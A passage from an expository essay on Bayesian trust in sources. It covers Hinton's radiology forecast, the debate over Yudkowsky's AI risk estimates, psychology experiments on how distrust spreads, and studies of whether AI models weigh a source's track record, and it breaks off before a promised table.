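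The few who expected the gold deserve more credit than the others deserve blame. In the first set of figures, 10 percent of good forecasters and 3 percent of poor ones expected it, so trust in a person who expected it rises from 0.90 to 0.97. But the listener should check why they expected it. Someone who says every year that AI is about to do everything was right about the Olympiad only because they always make the same prediction, like Olsson's meteorologist, who always forecasts rain and so is right on wet days.

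A shared error lowers the accuracy we should expect from the whole group on similar questions. After these results, a listener has reason to suspect that anyone's next forecast of a benchmark score is too low, but not to think worse of one forecaster than of the rest. Taking the median of the tournament's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation because individual errors partly cancelled out, but averaging more forecasts doesn't correct errors that are all in the same direction.

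If US growth reaches 5 percent a year, the economist's claim that AI would have no measurable effect will look foolish. But the median respondent in every group that Karger and colleagues surveyed expected 2.5 percent, and will be wrong by nearly as much.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The ten years are now over, and the remark has become a standard example of AI experts getting things wrong.

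Hinton's forecast was wrong about radiologists' jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. A recruiting platform counted 7,469 open positions in May 2026. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since the forecast, to more than 400. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that radiologists were still in demand in November 2026.

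The headcount is weaker evidence than it looks, because the population grew too. The number of radiologists rose by about 12 percent from 2010 to 2022, but only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 Americans, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. The supply of radiologists is also limited, so a fall in demand might reduce their pay without reducing their number, as *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* points out. The rising pay and the unfilled posts are therefore better evidence that Hinton was wrong.

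The remark was much more accurate as a forecast about technology. Companies released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases, though Mousa found that most could look for only one finding in one type of scan and did worse in real hospitals. In September 2026, researchers at Alibaba and several hospitals published RADAR, a model that looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》*, reports that RADAR did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists on CT scans from 300 patients, and that the three who beat it were all senior. The test doesn't show that RADAR would make better diagnoses on a ward, where doctors normally also know the patient's history and laboratory results. But ten years after Hinton's remark, AI could match most specialists at reading a difficult kind of scan.

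Radiologists kept their jobs partly for reasons that tell us little about whether Hinton understood neural networks. Reading scans is only part of their work, and took up 36 percent of their time in a 2012 study of three hospitals that Mousa cites. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Faster and cheaper scanning has also led doctors to order more scans.

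Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair defense of his claim about the technology, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists, which was plainly about the whole job.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the two parts in the same way. The prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images was within Hinton's expertise, but the recommendation depended on many things outside it. Making the recommendation was therefore what Ballantyne calls trespassing, which was especially easy to do here because the recommendation seems to follow directly from the prediction.

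Hinton wasn't alone. Gans recalls no objection from Richard Sutton or Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers who were on stage. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* notes that Sutton nods in the video. A year later Ezekiel Emanuel, a well-known oncologist, also said that radiologists would soon be out of work, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*. Gans admits he found the argument compelling at the time.

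AI researchers may have shared Hinton's error, but people who had studied radiologists' work were less likely to make it. Matthew Callstrom, who heads radiology at the Mayo Clinic, told Lohr that his department knew what the job involved and so hadn't expected AI to replace radiologists. Gans and his co-authors examined the same question for their book *Prediction Machines* and listed five tasks that people would still have to do, such as choosing which images to take and overruling the machine.

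A listener should therefore trust Hinton somewhat less on what will happen to occupations he hasn't studied, and should discount phrases such as "completely obvious" when he uses them on any subject. The listener should still trust his judgment of what neural networks will be able to do almost as much as before. His prediction was too early, but most people who doubted in 2016 that AI would ever match specialists at reading scans were further from the truth.

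### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop the argument that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. By 2022 he was saying that it almost certainly would. That June, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel took the risk seriously, but put it in the low-to-middle single digits, in percent, this century.

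The argument rests on Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel considers both forecasts clear failures.

The other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement discovering deep insights and writing an AI that would rapidly improve itself, without much computing power. Garfinkel replies that recent progress has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. But Hanson didn't foresee modern AI either, and praised a project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also says that Yudkowsky treated early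 arguments for AI risk as nearly conclusive even though they had large gaps, and that he has never publicly taken his failed forecasts into account.

Garfinkel acknowledges that the examples are cherry-picked and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. How much that matters depends on how many forecasts there were to pick from. A forecaster who is wrong one time in ten and another who is wrong three times in ten would both almost certainly have at least two failures in a hundred forecasts, so finding two would not help us tell them apart. With only five forecasts each, the chance of at least two failures is 8 percent for the better forecaster and 47 percent for the worse, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.8 in favour of the worse.

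Garfinkel originally meant to show that one dramatic, mistaken prediction lay behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career. With so few forecasts to count, the failures would have been informative about his reliability. But Garfinkel wasn't sure he could defend the list as representative, so he dropped the claim. Without it, the examples show that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong about important things, but they don't show how often he has been wrong.

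The relevance of the old forecasts is also debatable, because someone's views on nanotechnology at 20 may be weak evidence of what they know about AI at 40. Garfinkel answers that the nanotechnology forecast had the same form as the current one: both gave a very high probability to imminent doom from a new technology. This similarity is a good reason to suspect overconfidence, which can affect forecasts on any subject, but a much weaker reason to think that the danger from AI is imaginary.

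The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the most detailed reply in the comments. He argued that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that many people with cleaner records have never made a bold claim. If listeners lose trust in people whenever a bold claim fails, they will end up trusting cautious people who mostly repeat the average opinion and who may themselves be deferring to others. Ngo also pointed out that the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. He considered this much stronger evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

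Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative but denied that this makes his probabilities unusually accurate. A person who generates many original ideas will be a good guide to what is worth investigating, even if half the ideas are wrong. But someone deciding how to divide money between AI safety and pandemic prevention needs to know whether the risk from AI is nearer 5 or 99 percent.

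Ngo replied that even this decision depends less on the exact probability than it seems. He accepted that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but proposed correcting for that and then giving his view considerable weight. If Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of the claims behind a research project and Ngo is 10 percent sure, halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30 percent of the weight yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 0.2. That is about twice Ngo's own estimate, and a factor of two rarely decides whether to fund something so uncertain.

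Another commenter objected that the differences can be far larger. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99 percent, work on preventing catastrophic pandemics matters in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 percent, that work keeps more than half its value.

Garfinkel has the better case on probabilities, but later conceded that the post hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's failures against his experience and early insight. Ngo's correction is more useful than trusting Yudkowsky less across the board, because it means discounting his certainty while judging his arguments separately. Neither side could settle whether the forecast of extinction is right, and the tournament's results suggest that an excellent short-run record wouldn't have told us much about it.

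### How sure the listener can be

All these comparisons assume that the listener can recognise a bad judgment about AI, but judgments that looked bad have often turned out to be right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning with puzzles made of coloured squares, rose only from 0 percent in 2020 to 5 percent in 2024, and many people expected real progress to take years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored above 75 percent. Anyone who had predicted that score in the summer would have seemed to be exaggerating. The Olympiad gold followed seven months after o3's result.

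Sceptical claims about AI in medicine have also become outdated quickly. Mousa wrote in 2025 that every new question about a scan needed its own model, and Gans wrote that AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without being told what to look for. Within about a year, a model called RADAR was checking abdominal scans for 146 conditions. According to the paper *RADAR*, the model learned from more than 400,000 examinations and doctors' reports on them, without anyone labelling the images by hand.

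Other bold claims failed. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Six months later this may have been true of some teams at his company, but it wasn't true of programmers in general. In July 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's driverless taxi service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year. At the end of the year it operated in two metropolitan areas, with Tesla employees still in most of the cars. Both men run companies that benefit when people believe such forecasts, so the listener should have expected them whether or not they were true.

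These cases are also cherry-picked, so they can't show how often surprising claims about AI come true. They suggest that people have tended to underestimate what AI systems could do and overestimate how fast they would change ordinary work. If so, the listener's uncertainty should depend on the claim. This record gives little support to an expert who says that AI systems are about to stop improving. It gives more support to the economist's claim about growth, because growth depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what it can do.

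Suppose the listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that their whole picture of AI's economic effects is no better than guesswork. If so, claims like the economist's are as likely to be true as false. If the picture is sound, the economist's claim has a probability of 10 percent. The claim's overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.22. In the model with perfect and useless sources, trust now falls from 0.90 to 0.80, instead of to 0.64 as before. In the model with degrees of reliability, starting from beta(18,2), trust falls to 0.89.

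A listener's doubt about their own picture matters more when the economist makes several surprising claims. The table shows trust after three such claims about AI's economic effects, in the model with perfect and useless sources. Each claim has a probability of 10 percent if the listener's picture is sound and 50 percent if it isn't. Trust starts at 0.90, and *a* is 0.5.

| How the listener treats their own view of AI | Trust after three surprising claims |
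|---|---|
| Certain that it is sound (each claim 10 percent likely) | 0.07 |
| Unsure, but treats the claims as unrelated (each 22 percent likely) | 0.43 |
| Unsure, and sees that one mistaken picture could explain all three surprises | 0.73 |

In the last row, the listener also becomes 80 percent sure that their own picture of AI was no better than guesswork. With a real expert, the change should be smaller, because the model assumes that a reliable economist is never wrong. But the comparison between the rows holds more generally. When a source with a good record keeps saying surprising things about a subject such as AI, the listener may have misunderstood the subject, and should look for verified facts about it before lowering their trust in the source again.

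## How people extend trust and distrust from one claim to others

The listener in these examples follows rules that philosophers and statisticians have worked out. Psychologists have studied how people without such rules judge a source who says something odd and then speaks about another subject. In some experiments people came close to the Bayesian answer, but in others political disagreement distorted their view of unrelated skills.

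### After one odd claim

Collins and colleagues asked 131 people, many of them from Lund University in Sweden, to rate the reliability of several characters from 0 to 10. Some participants were told that one character, Michael, was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was a drug addict. Participants then read Michael's advice for treating a severe cough, which was either to drink plenty of fluids or to take valium, a sedative, and rated him again. Across six topics, expected claims raised the average rating by 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12.

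The researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people from an online marketplace for paid tasks. Expected claims again raised the rating, by 0.51 points. Unexpected claims lowered it by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

The unexpected claims may have surprised the second group less. Other people from the same two pools rated how convincing the claims were before learning who made them. The unexpected claims averaged 2.96 out of 10 in the first pool and 4.31 in the second. Suppose we treat these ratings as probabilities of 0.30 and 0.43, and start trust at 0.5. In the model where sources are either perfect or useless, with *a* at 0.5, trust should fall by about 1.3 points on the ten-point scale in the first pool and 0.4 in the second. In the model with degrees of reliability, starting from beta(1,1), it should fall by 0.7 and 0.2. How convincing a claim sounds is only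 roughly a probability, but the actual falls of 1.12 and 0.2 are about what a Bayesian would recommend.

A third experiment, with 416 people, tested whether the lost trust affects the next claim, without ever mentioning reliability. Participants imagined overhearing Michael recommend one of the two cough remedies to someone else. Later in the story, he told them that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Across five such stories, people rated the second claim 0.64 points less convincing after an unexpected first claim than after an expected one.

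A Bayesian could defend this too. In the model with degrees of reliability, belief in a claim that started at 50 percent ends up equal to mean trust in the source. The gap of 0.64 in belief should therefore match the gap in trust between sources who made expected and unexpected claims. The trust gap was 0.71 in the second experiment, which used the same first claims, so people seem to have carried nearly all of the change in trust over to the next claim. But the two claims were always on related subjects, such as a horse race and a yacht race, so the results don't show whether an odd claim about medicine would make people doubt a claim about a yacht race.

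In two related experiments, people rated a claim as less convincing after an unreliable character endorsed it, by 0.72 points in one and 1.73 in the other. This result is harder to defend. A drug addict may have a motive to recommend valium for a cough, which makes the advice worthless but gives no reason to think valium is a worse cough remedy than it seemed before. However, participants were asked how "convincing" the claim was, not how likely it was to be true, so some may have rated how persuasive the speaker was.

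Collins and colleagues point out that people hear unexpected claims far more often than claims they know to be false, so this loss of trust could add a good deal to political polarisation.

### When other experts agree

Trust that falls after a surprising claim can recover when other experts make the same claim. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, asked 100 people how likely the UK stock market was to fall by more than 30 percent within six months. The average answer was 0.29, and participants rated economists' reliability at 0.64. An economist then said that a crash was completely certain. Trust in that economist fell, although belief in the crash rose. After two more economists said the same, trust in the first rose back to 0.62 and belief in the crash reached 0.65.

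These changes are in the right direction. If independent experts agree on something improbable, it is more likely to be true, and their agreement should also raise trust in the first expert who said it. But people moved much less than the model with perfect and useless sources would, given the same starting figures and *a* at 0.5. In that model, three independent endorsements raise belief in the crash to 0.97 and trust in each economist to 0.76. The participants' caution is easy to defend, because real economists read the same data and one another's forecasts, so three of them provide less evidence than three independent witnesses.

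Participants also recognised a shared source of error. When they learned that all three economists had studied at the same school, which had a reputation for sloppy teaching and outdated methods, trust fell to 0.34 and belief in the crash fell to 0.32, almost back to where it had started. If the school had an excellent reputation, trust was 0.56 and belief was 0.55. Similarly, if two other economists agree that AI won't affect growth, the listener should find out whether they reached that view separately before restoring any trust in the first economist.

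### Political agreement and unrelated skill

People are fairly good at judging sources when they can see the outcomes. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which participants on an imaginary planet decided whether a blue or a green policy was better, with advice from news stations that each had a panel of five experts. Each expert at one station was right 75 percent of the time, at another 50 percent, and at a third 25 percent. When participants found out the right answer after every choice, they learned to tell the stations apart roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, though they started out assuming that each station was helpful. A fourth station favoured blue policies, and participants struggled to notice this bias when the feedback was unreliable.

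Unlike the stations, the sources in *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) had political opinions that participants could share or oppose. Participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" and also gave their opinions on political statements. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four sources, which they were told were other people but were actually computer programs. The researchers had set these programs to agree with the participant on 80 or 20 percent of the political statements and to be right about 80 or 50 percent of the shapes. Participants then rated each source's skill at sorting shapes from 0 to 100 and chose whose answers to see on new shapes, expecting a bonus for good performance. The table gives the results of two experiments, with 97 and 101 people.

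| Source | Rated skill at shapes | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 75 and 72 | 33% and 33% |
| Like-minded but guessing | 69 and 67 | 30% and 27% |
| Opposed but accurate | 63 and 62 | 24% and 23% |
| Opposed and guessing | 56 and 58 | 13% and 18% |

In both experiments, people rated the like-minded guesser above the accurate source who disagreed with them about politics. They also chose to hear from the guesser more often, though in the second experiment that difference could be due to chance.

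A Bayesian could start with a higher opinion of like-minded people, but not nearly high enough to produce this ranking. Each participant saw 20 shape answers from each source, of which the accurate sources got about 16 right and the guessers about 10. To prefer the guesser after that, a participant would have had to start out expecting like-minded people to be right 20 percentage points more often, and hold that opinion as firmly as if it rested on more than 30 checked answers. Nobody has that much evidence connecting people's politics to their accuracy about shapes. Marks and colleagues attribute the result to the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect improves our opinion of them in others.

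The size of the effect is less certain. The study excluded more than a third of participants before the second part because they could not correctly say which sources shared their politics. Those who remained had paid close attention to the sources' politics, and people who ignored it might have judged the sources' skill better. The political questions also alternated with the shapes, which made it hard to remember which source had been right about what.

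Even within one subject, agreement can distort how people judge a source's record. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged financial assets and saw others' judgments before learning the outcome. They gave others much credit for correct judgments they had agreed with, but hardly any for correct judgments they had disagreed with. They should have done the reverse, because a source who is right where the listener was wrong has shown some knowledge the listener lacked, whereas both may be right about an easy question.

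### Disagreement about values

Abortion and trade policy are also separate subjects, but a listener may be able to infer something about a speaker's view on one from their view on the other. In *Disagreement Spillovers*, Bonomi (2024) surveyed about 3,000 Americans on their views of abortion, then showed most of them a passage from a political speech that argued for or against joining the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement. For some readers, the speaker also took a position on abortion.

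Readers who disagreed with the speaker about abortion were much harder to persuade about trade. When the speech supported a trade agreement, their support for it was 13 percentage points lower than that of readers who saw only the trade passage. When the speech opposed the agreement, their support was 20 points higher. Agreeing with the speaker about abortion made no clear difference in either case. The effect disappeared when the two passages came from different speakers, so the abortion passage must have changed how readers saw the person talking about trade. The effect was about as large when the speaker belonged to no party, so the abortion passage wasn't just a clue to the speaker's party.

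Bonomi gives two Bayesian explanations for why readers who disagree with a speaker about abortion might distrust the speaker's economic advice. They may think that people with the wrong view of abortion are less competent in general, or that such people want different things from economic policy. Among readers who disagreed about abortion, support for the trade agreement after a speech in its favour was 11 points lower than among people who had read nothing. The second explanation can account for this result, because advice from someone with opposing goals is a reason to do the reverse, while advice from an incompetent speaker would only be uninformative.

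Both explanations predict that agreement should help. It didn't, and Bonomi takes this as evidence that readers weren't updating as Bayesians, because a Bayesian's response to an unknown speaker is an average of the responses to a speaker who agrees about abortion and one who disagrees. If disagreement makes the speech less persuasive, agreement must make it more so. With even odds that an unknown speaker agrees, the gains should equal the losses, which were 13 and 20 points. The measured gains were about 2 points and 1 point.

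But the gain would be smaller if readers assumed that an unknown speaker probably shared their view. If they thought the chance was three in four, agreement should add only a third as much as disagreement takes away, or about 4 and 7 points. Both figures are just within the experiment's margin of error. A Bayesian could therefore still defend the readers, but only by assuming that people on both sides of the abortion debate expect most strangers to agree with them. Bonomi proposes instead that a threat to people's moral values makes them identify more strongly with their own group and then move away from whatever the other group seems to believe.

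Distrust didn't spread the other way. Disagreeing with a speaker about trade or taxes didn't make people less receptive to the speaker's views on abortion or on adoption by transgender people. This is easier to defend, because respondents were more confident that they already knew the right social policies, so they had less reason to listen to anybody about them.

These results may overstate how much people would discount an inflation forecast from someone whose values they disliked, because deciding whether to join a trade agreement depends partly on values and predicting inflation doesn't.

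### Children

According to Rakoczy et al. (2015), children as young as three or four prefer to learn new words and facts from people who have been right before, and from those who seem knowledgeable or confident. Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011) describe experiments in which young children accepted claims more readily from someone with an accurate record than from someone who had made mistakes.

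An accurate record can outweigh other reasons for trust. Hermes et al. (2018) report that older preschoolers believed an accurate stranger over a familiar person who had been wrong, and a reliable dissenter over an unreliable majority. *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal* describes how children, as they grow up, become more sensitive to how often a speaker has been right, whether there was a good excuse for a mistake, and whether the speaker has something to gain.

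Koenig and Jaswal, in *Characterizing Children’s Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, asked whether children expect expertise in one subject to extend to unrelated subjects (a "halo" effect) or expect incompetence to do so (a "pitchfork" effect). In their first study, 32 three- and four-year-olds learned that one person knew more about dogs than another. According to Hermes et al.'s summary, outside a person's own field, children avoid someone who has shown incompetence but don't prefer an expert to someone they know nothing about.

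This asymmetry makes sense if the mistake is one that hardly any adult makes. Suppose that 2 percent of adults are joking or confused and misname a cat half the time, while other adults do so once in a thousand times. Someone who calls a cat a cow is then about 91 percent likely to be joking or confused, and children should doubt what that person says about anything. Knowing the names of rare dogs is much weaker evidence about other subjects, because it probably reflects an interest in dogs. The reasoning doesn't apply to an economist who may be wrong about AI, since plenty of otherwise competent people are wrong about it.

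### Guessing what an AI system can do from one answer

People also have to decide how far to trust AI systems, usually after seeing only a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to the next. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

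For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would make people change their estimate, and used it to predict reactions to many more pairs. It predicted a change 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, people who saw a model get a simple question about colours wrong doubted that it could handle a difficult chemistry question, while seeing a right answer made little difference.

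If a person can do advanced chemistry, it's reasonable to infer that they know their colours, because almost everyone who can do the first can do the second. This kind of inference is less reliable for language models, which have a less familiar mix of strengths. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly tracked the positions of players who swapped places in a football match, then failed a nearly identical problem. In another, a model correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on but couldn't pick out which of two actions was clearly wrong.

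A more capable model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. A user who sees the second succeed at advanced calculus will probably trust it with all three kinds of question, and if the three kinds are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong.

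To test for this effect, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight models. For each question, let *b* be the estimated probability that a person gives to a correct answer, and let *y* be 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

$$y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where α is how much an error costs compared with the benefit of a right answer. The researchers averaged this over pairs of questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. When α is 1, it is worth using the model for any question it has more than a 50 percent chance of getting right. When α is 99, the chance has to be above 99 percent.

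GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50 percent threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99 percent (0.379). At the 99 percent threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly the average chance people gave the model of being wrong on those questions. A score of 0.379 therefore means that people would have given GPT-4, on average, a better than 60 percent chance of correctly answering questions it got wrong.

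The ranking at the 99 percent threshold is weaker evidence than this overconfidence. Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best score there, 0.392, but a gap of 0.013 in a sample of 500 question pairs may be partly chance. All eight models are now several generations old, but people were overconfident about each of them, and a newer model would cause the same problem if its failures were still hard to guess from its successes.

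### Mistakes by AI tools and by experts who use them

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested the expectation that an AI tool loses more trust by failing at easy tasks than at hard ones. The 577 participants watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The rules made it best to bid exactly what the chance was worth, so someone 60 percent sure of success should bid 30 cents.

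Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. A Bayesian who started from a uniform prior would have bid about 42, 33 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have bid less because they doubted their ability. But if that doubt lowered every bid in the same proportion, bids would still have fallen by 40 percent between one error and five. They fell by only 22 percent, so people seem to have reacted too weakly to the tool's record.

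Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference to the bids, which averaged 23 and 25 cents. Ignoring difficulty was reasonable here, because the total number of errors was the same and the new diagrams were a mixture of easy and hard. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. They also had a larger effect on people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, who bid 9 cents less after five easy errors than people who followed the subject closely. Those who rarely followed it may have judged the tool as they would a person, expecting someone who fails at easy tasks to fail at hard ones too.

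When an expert works with AI, a mistake could lower trust in either of them. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for blood clots. The technician made either two mistakes or none, and always corrected any mistakes, so every scan ended well. In different versions, the technician checked the scan against a reference book, asked an AI assistant to check it, or worked while the AI monitored everything automatically. The researchers combined the results with those of an earlier experiment in which 157 people judged an academic adviser.

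The human expert's mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the expert, including integrity and goodwill, even though the final result was good. Blaming the expert is fair, since the AI never made an error. Trust in the AI, and in the expert and AI as a team, didn't change significantly. But people who saw the AI catch two real mistakes had more reason to trust it than people who only saw it approve a good scan, because a useless assistant that approved everything would also have approved that scan.

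Automatic monitoring also made the technician seem more expert. The average rating of expertise was 5.71 with automatic AI, compared with 4.99 when the technician had to ask for help and 4.61 with the reference book. The monitoring may have made the whole clinic look more professional, but it is weak evidence of the technician's own skill.

The lower ratings for integrity and goodwill are hard to justify unless the mistakes suggested carelessness. *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis* describes an experiment that largely ruled out carelessness. Participants read about a physician, a mechanic and a financial adviser who had each examined the problem thoroughly before acting. They still rated those who made a mistake as less moral than those who didn't.

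### Too much distrust and too little

People err most when they judge a whole person by a view they dislike or by one honest mistake. Political opinions don't indicate how well someone sorts shapes, so they should have had almost no effect on trust in that experiment. In the terms of the courtroom maxim, participants treated disagreement or error almost as if it were a lie. In the same way, people could trust an economist less on inflation because a remark about AI sounds like the other side's politics, even if the economist's record justifies that trust.

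Distrust spreads too little when the evidence is a plain count of failures, as with the drawing tool, or when a source's successes look impressive. Someone who has watched an AI system solve a hard problem may go on trusting it with a simpler one that it can't do. A listener is likely to be just as lenient with an economist they agree with, and may hardly notice several failed forecasts. The people sorting shapes showed this leniency even though they saw who was right after every answer, so seeing the record isn't enough to prevent it. Writing down each source's hits and misses, without noting the source's politics, would probably have helped them more than sorting another twenty shapes.

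## How AI systems weigh a source's record

In several experiments, AI models could tell which source was better but made little use of that knowledge. They should be well placed to judge a source by its record, since they can read a long list of hits and misses in seconds. AI evaluators, the systems that people use to judge claims, sources or other people's work, constantly need to make such judgments. A search assistant that finds two websites disagreeing about inflation must decide which to believe. An agent that combines advice from other agents must decide how much weight to give each one. A model that grades research proposals could consider how the researchers' earlier projects turned out.

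### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) describe a test called Learn2Discern in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model what figure a news site had given, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and the 132 news sites ranged from very reliable to very unreliable.

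A model that weighs sources sensibly should change its answer more when a site is more reliable. But when two sites gave the same figure for the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51 or 52 percent of the time. A site's popularity affected the answers about twice as much as its reliability did, but both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models did no better, though the newest one tested, GPT-5, is now more than a year old.

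To test whether the models misjudged the sites or judged them correctly but ignored the result, the researchers had the models rate each site before answering again. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' actual reliability scores, so the models had a rough idea of which sites were good. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but at only 0.09 with the actual scores. Both failures matter, because if a model rated every site perfectly but used its ratings no better than these models did, its answer changes would still correlate at only about 0.46 with the actual scores.

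Ignoring the sites' reliability, as the models did, was somewhat defensible because a news site's general rating may be a poor guide to how accurately it reports survey results from 1973. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a source's credibility can depend on the claim.

That excuse is weaker in the experiments in *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), where the researchers told the models how often each source's earlier reports had been correct. In each fictional case, two sources contradicted each other, one with 7 of 8 earlier reports correct and the other with 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged.

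A listener with no prior view of either source would now expect one to be right 80 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. If nothing else distinguishes their reports, the better source's answer is four times as likely to be true as the other's, so swapping the records should reverse every choice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reversed every choice. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5 percent of the time when asked, but the swap had no net effect on its choices. The effect was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 88 for Kimi-K2.6, and all three almost always identified the better record.

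Changing the instructions can make a model give more weight to a source's record. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of the swap rose from 1 to 26 points when the records and other relevant facts were restated before the question. It rose to 64 when the researchers organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence. A related model of the same size improved about as much, but a smaller one hardly responded. The larger models could use a source's record, but often didn't without instructions on how to do so.

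### Advice from sources that are never right

Some models are also influenced by advice that they should ignore or reverse. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, 2026) gave small models four-option multiple-choice questions with hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". The dog's opinion raised the odds of the suggested answer about as much as a friend's did, and a professor's raised them further.

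In another experiment, the prompt stated how often the source was right. Suppose a source gives the correct answer with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. If X is correct, the source says X with probability *r*. If X is wrong, the source says X with probability (1 − *r*)/3. The likelihood ratio of its advice is therefore

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

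A source that is right 25 percent of the time has a ratio of 1, so its advice should change nothing. One that is never right has a ratio of 0, so its advice should rule out the answer it suggests. Yet both models in this experiment, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, moved towards the suggested answer in both cases.

The source's stated accuracy affected the models' answers, but far too little. When it rises from 5 to 95 percent, the factor by which the advice multiplies the odds of the suggested answer should grow about 360-fold. It grew about 4-fold in Qwen and 1.5-fold in Gemma. Advice from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the suggested answer by about half.

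A user who quotes a dog might be hinting at their own opinion, but that doesn't justify following a source the prompt describes as never right. The models also moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could respond to explicit negative advice. In some of their written reasoning, they treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction. These models are very small, and Guo and colleagues didn't test whether large ones make the same mistake.

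### From river levels to goats and ghosts

These experiments tested a source on one kind of question. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, asks how far a good record carries over to other subjects. The main experiment is set in Harrow, an imaginary riverside village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast the river's state every week. The prompt shows 20 weeks of forecasts and outcomes, in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10.

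Six models then judged explanations for events in the village. Each event had a natural and a spiritual explanation. For example, a summer fever might come from the goat pens or from the spirits of the burial ground. Guan compared how likely a model thought an explanation was when the better forecaster endorsed it and when the worse one did. The table gives the difference in percentage points. In the last two columns, the prompt told the model that it had always lived in Harrow, where everyone knows that spirits exist.

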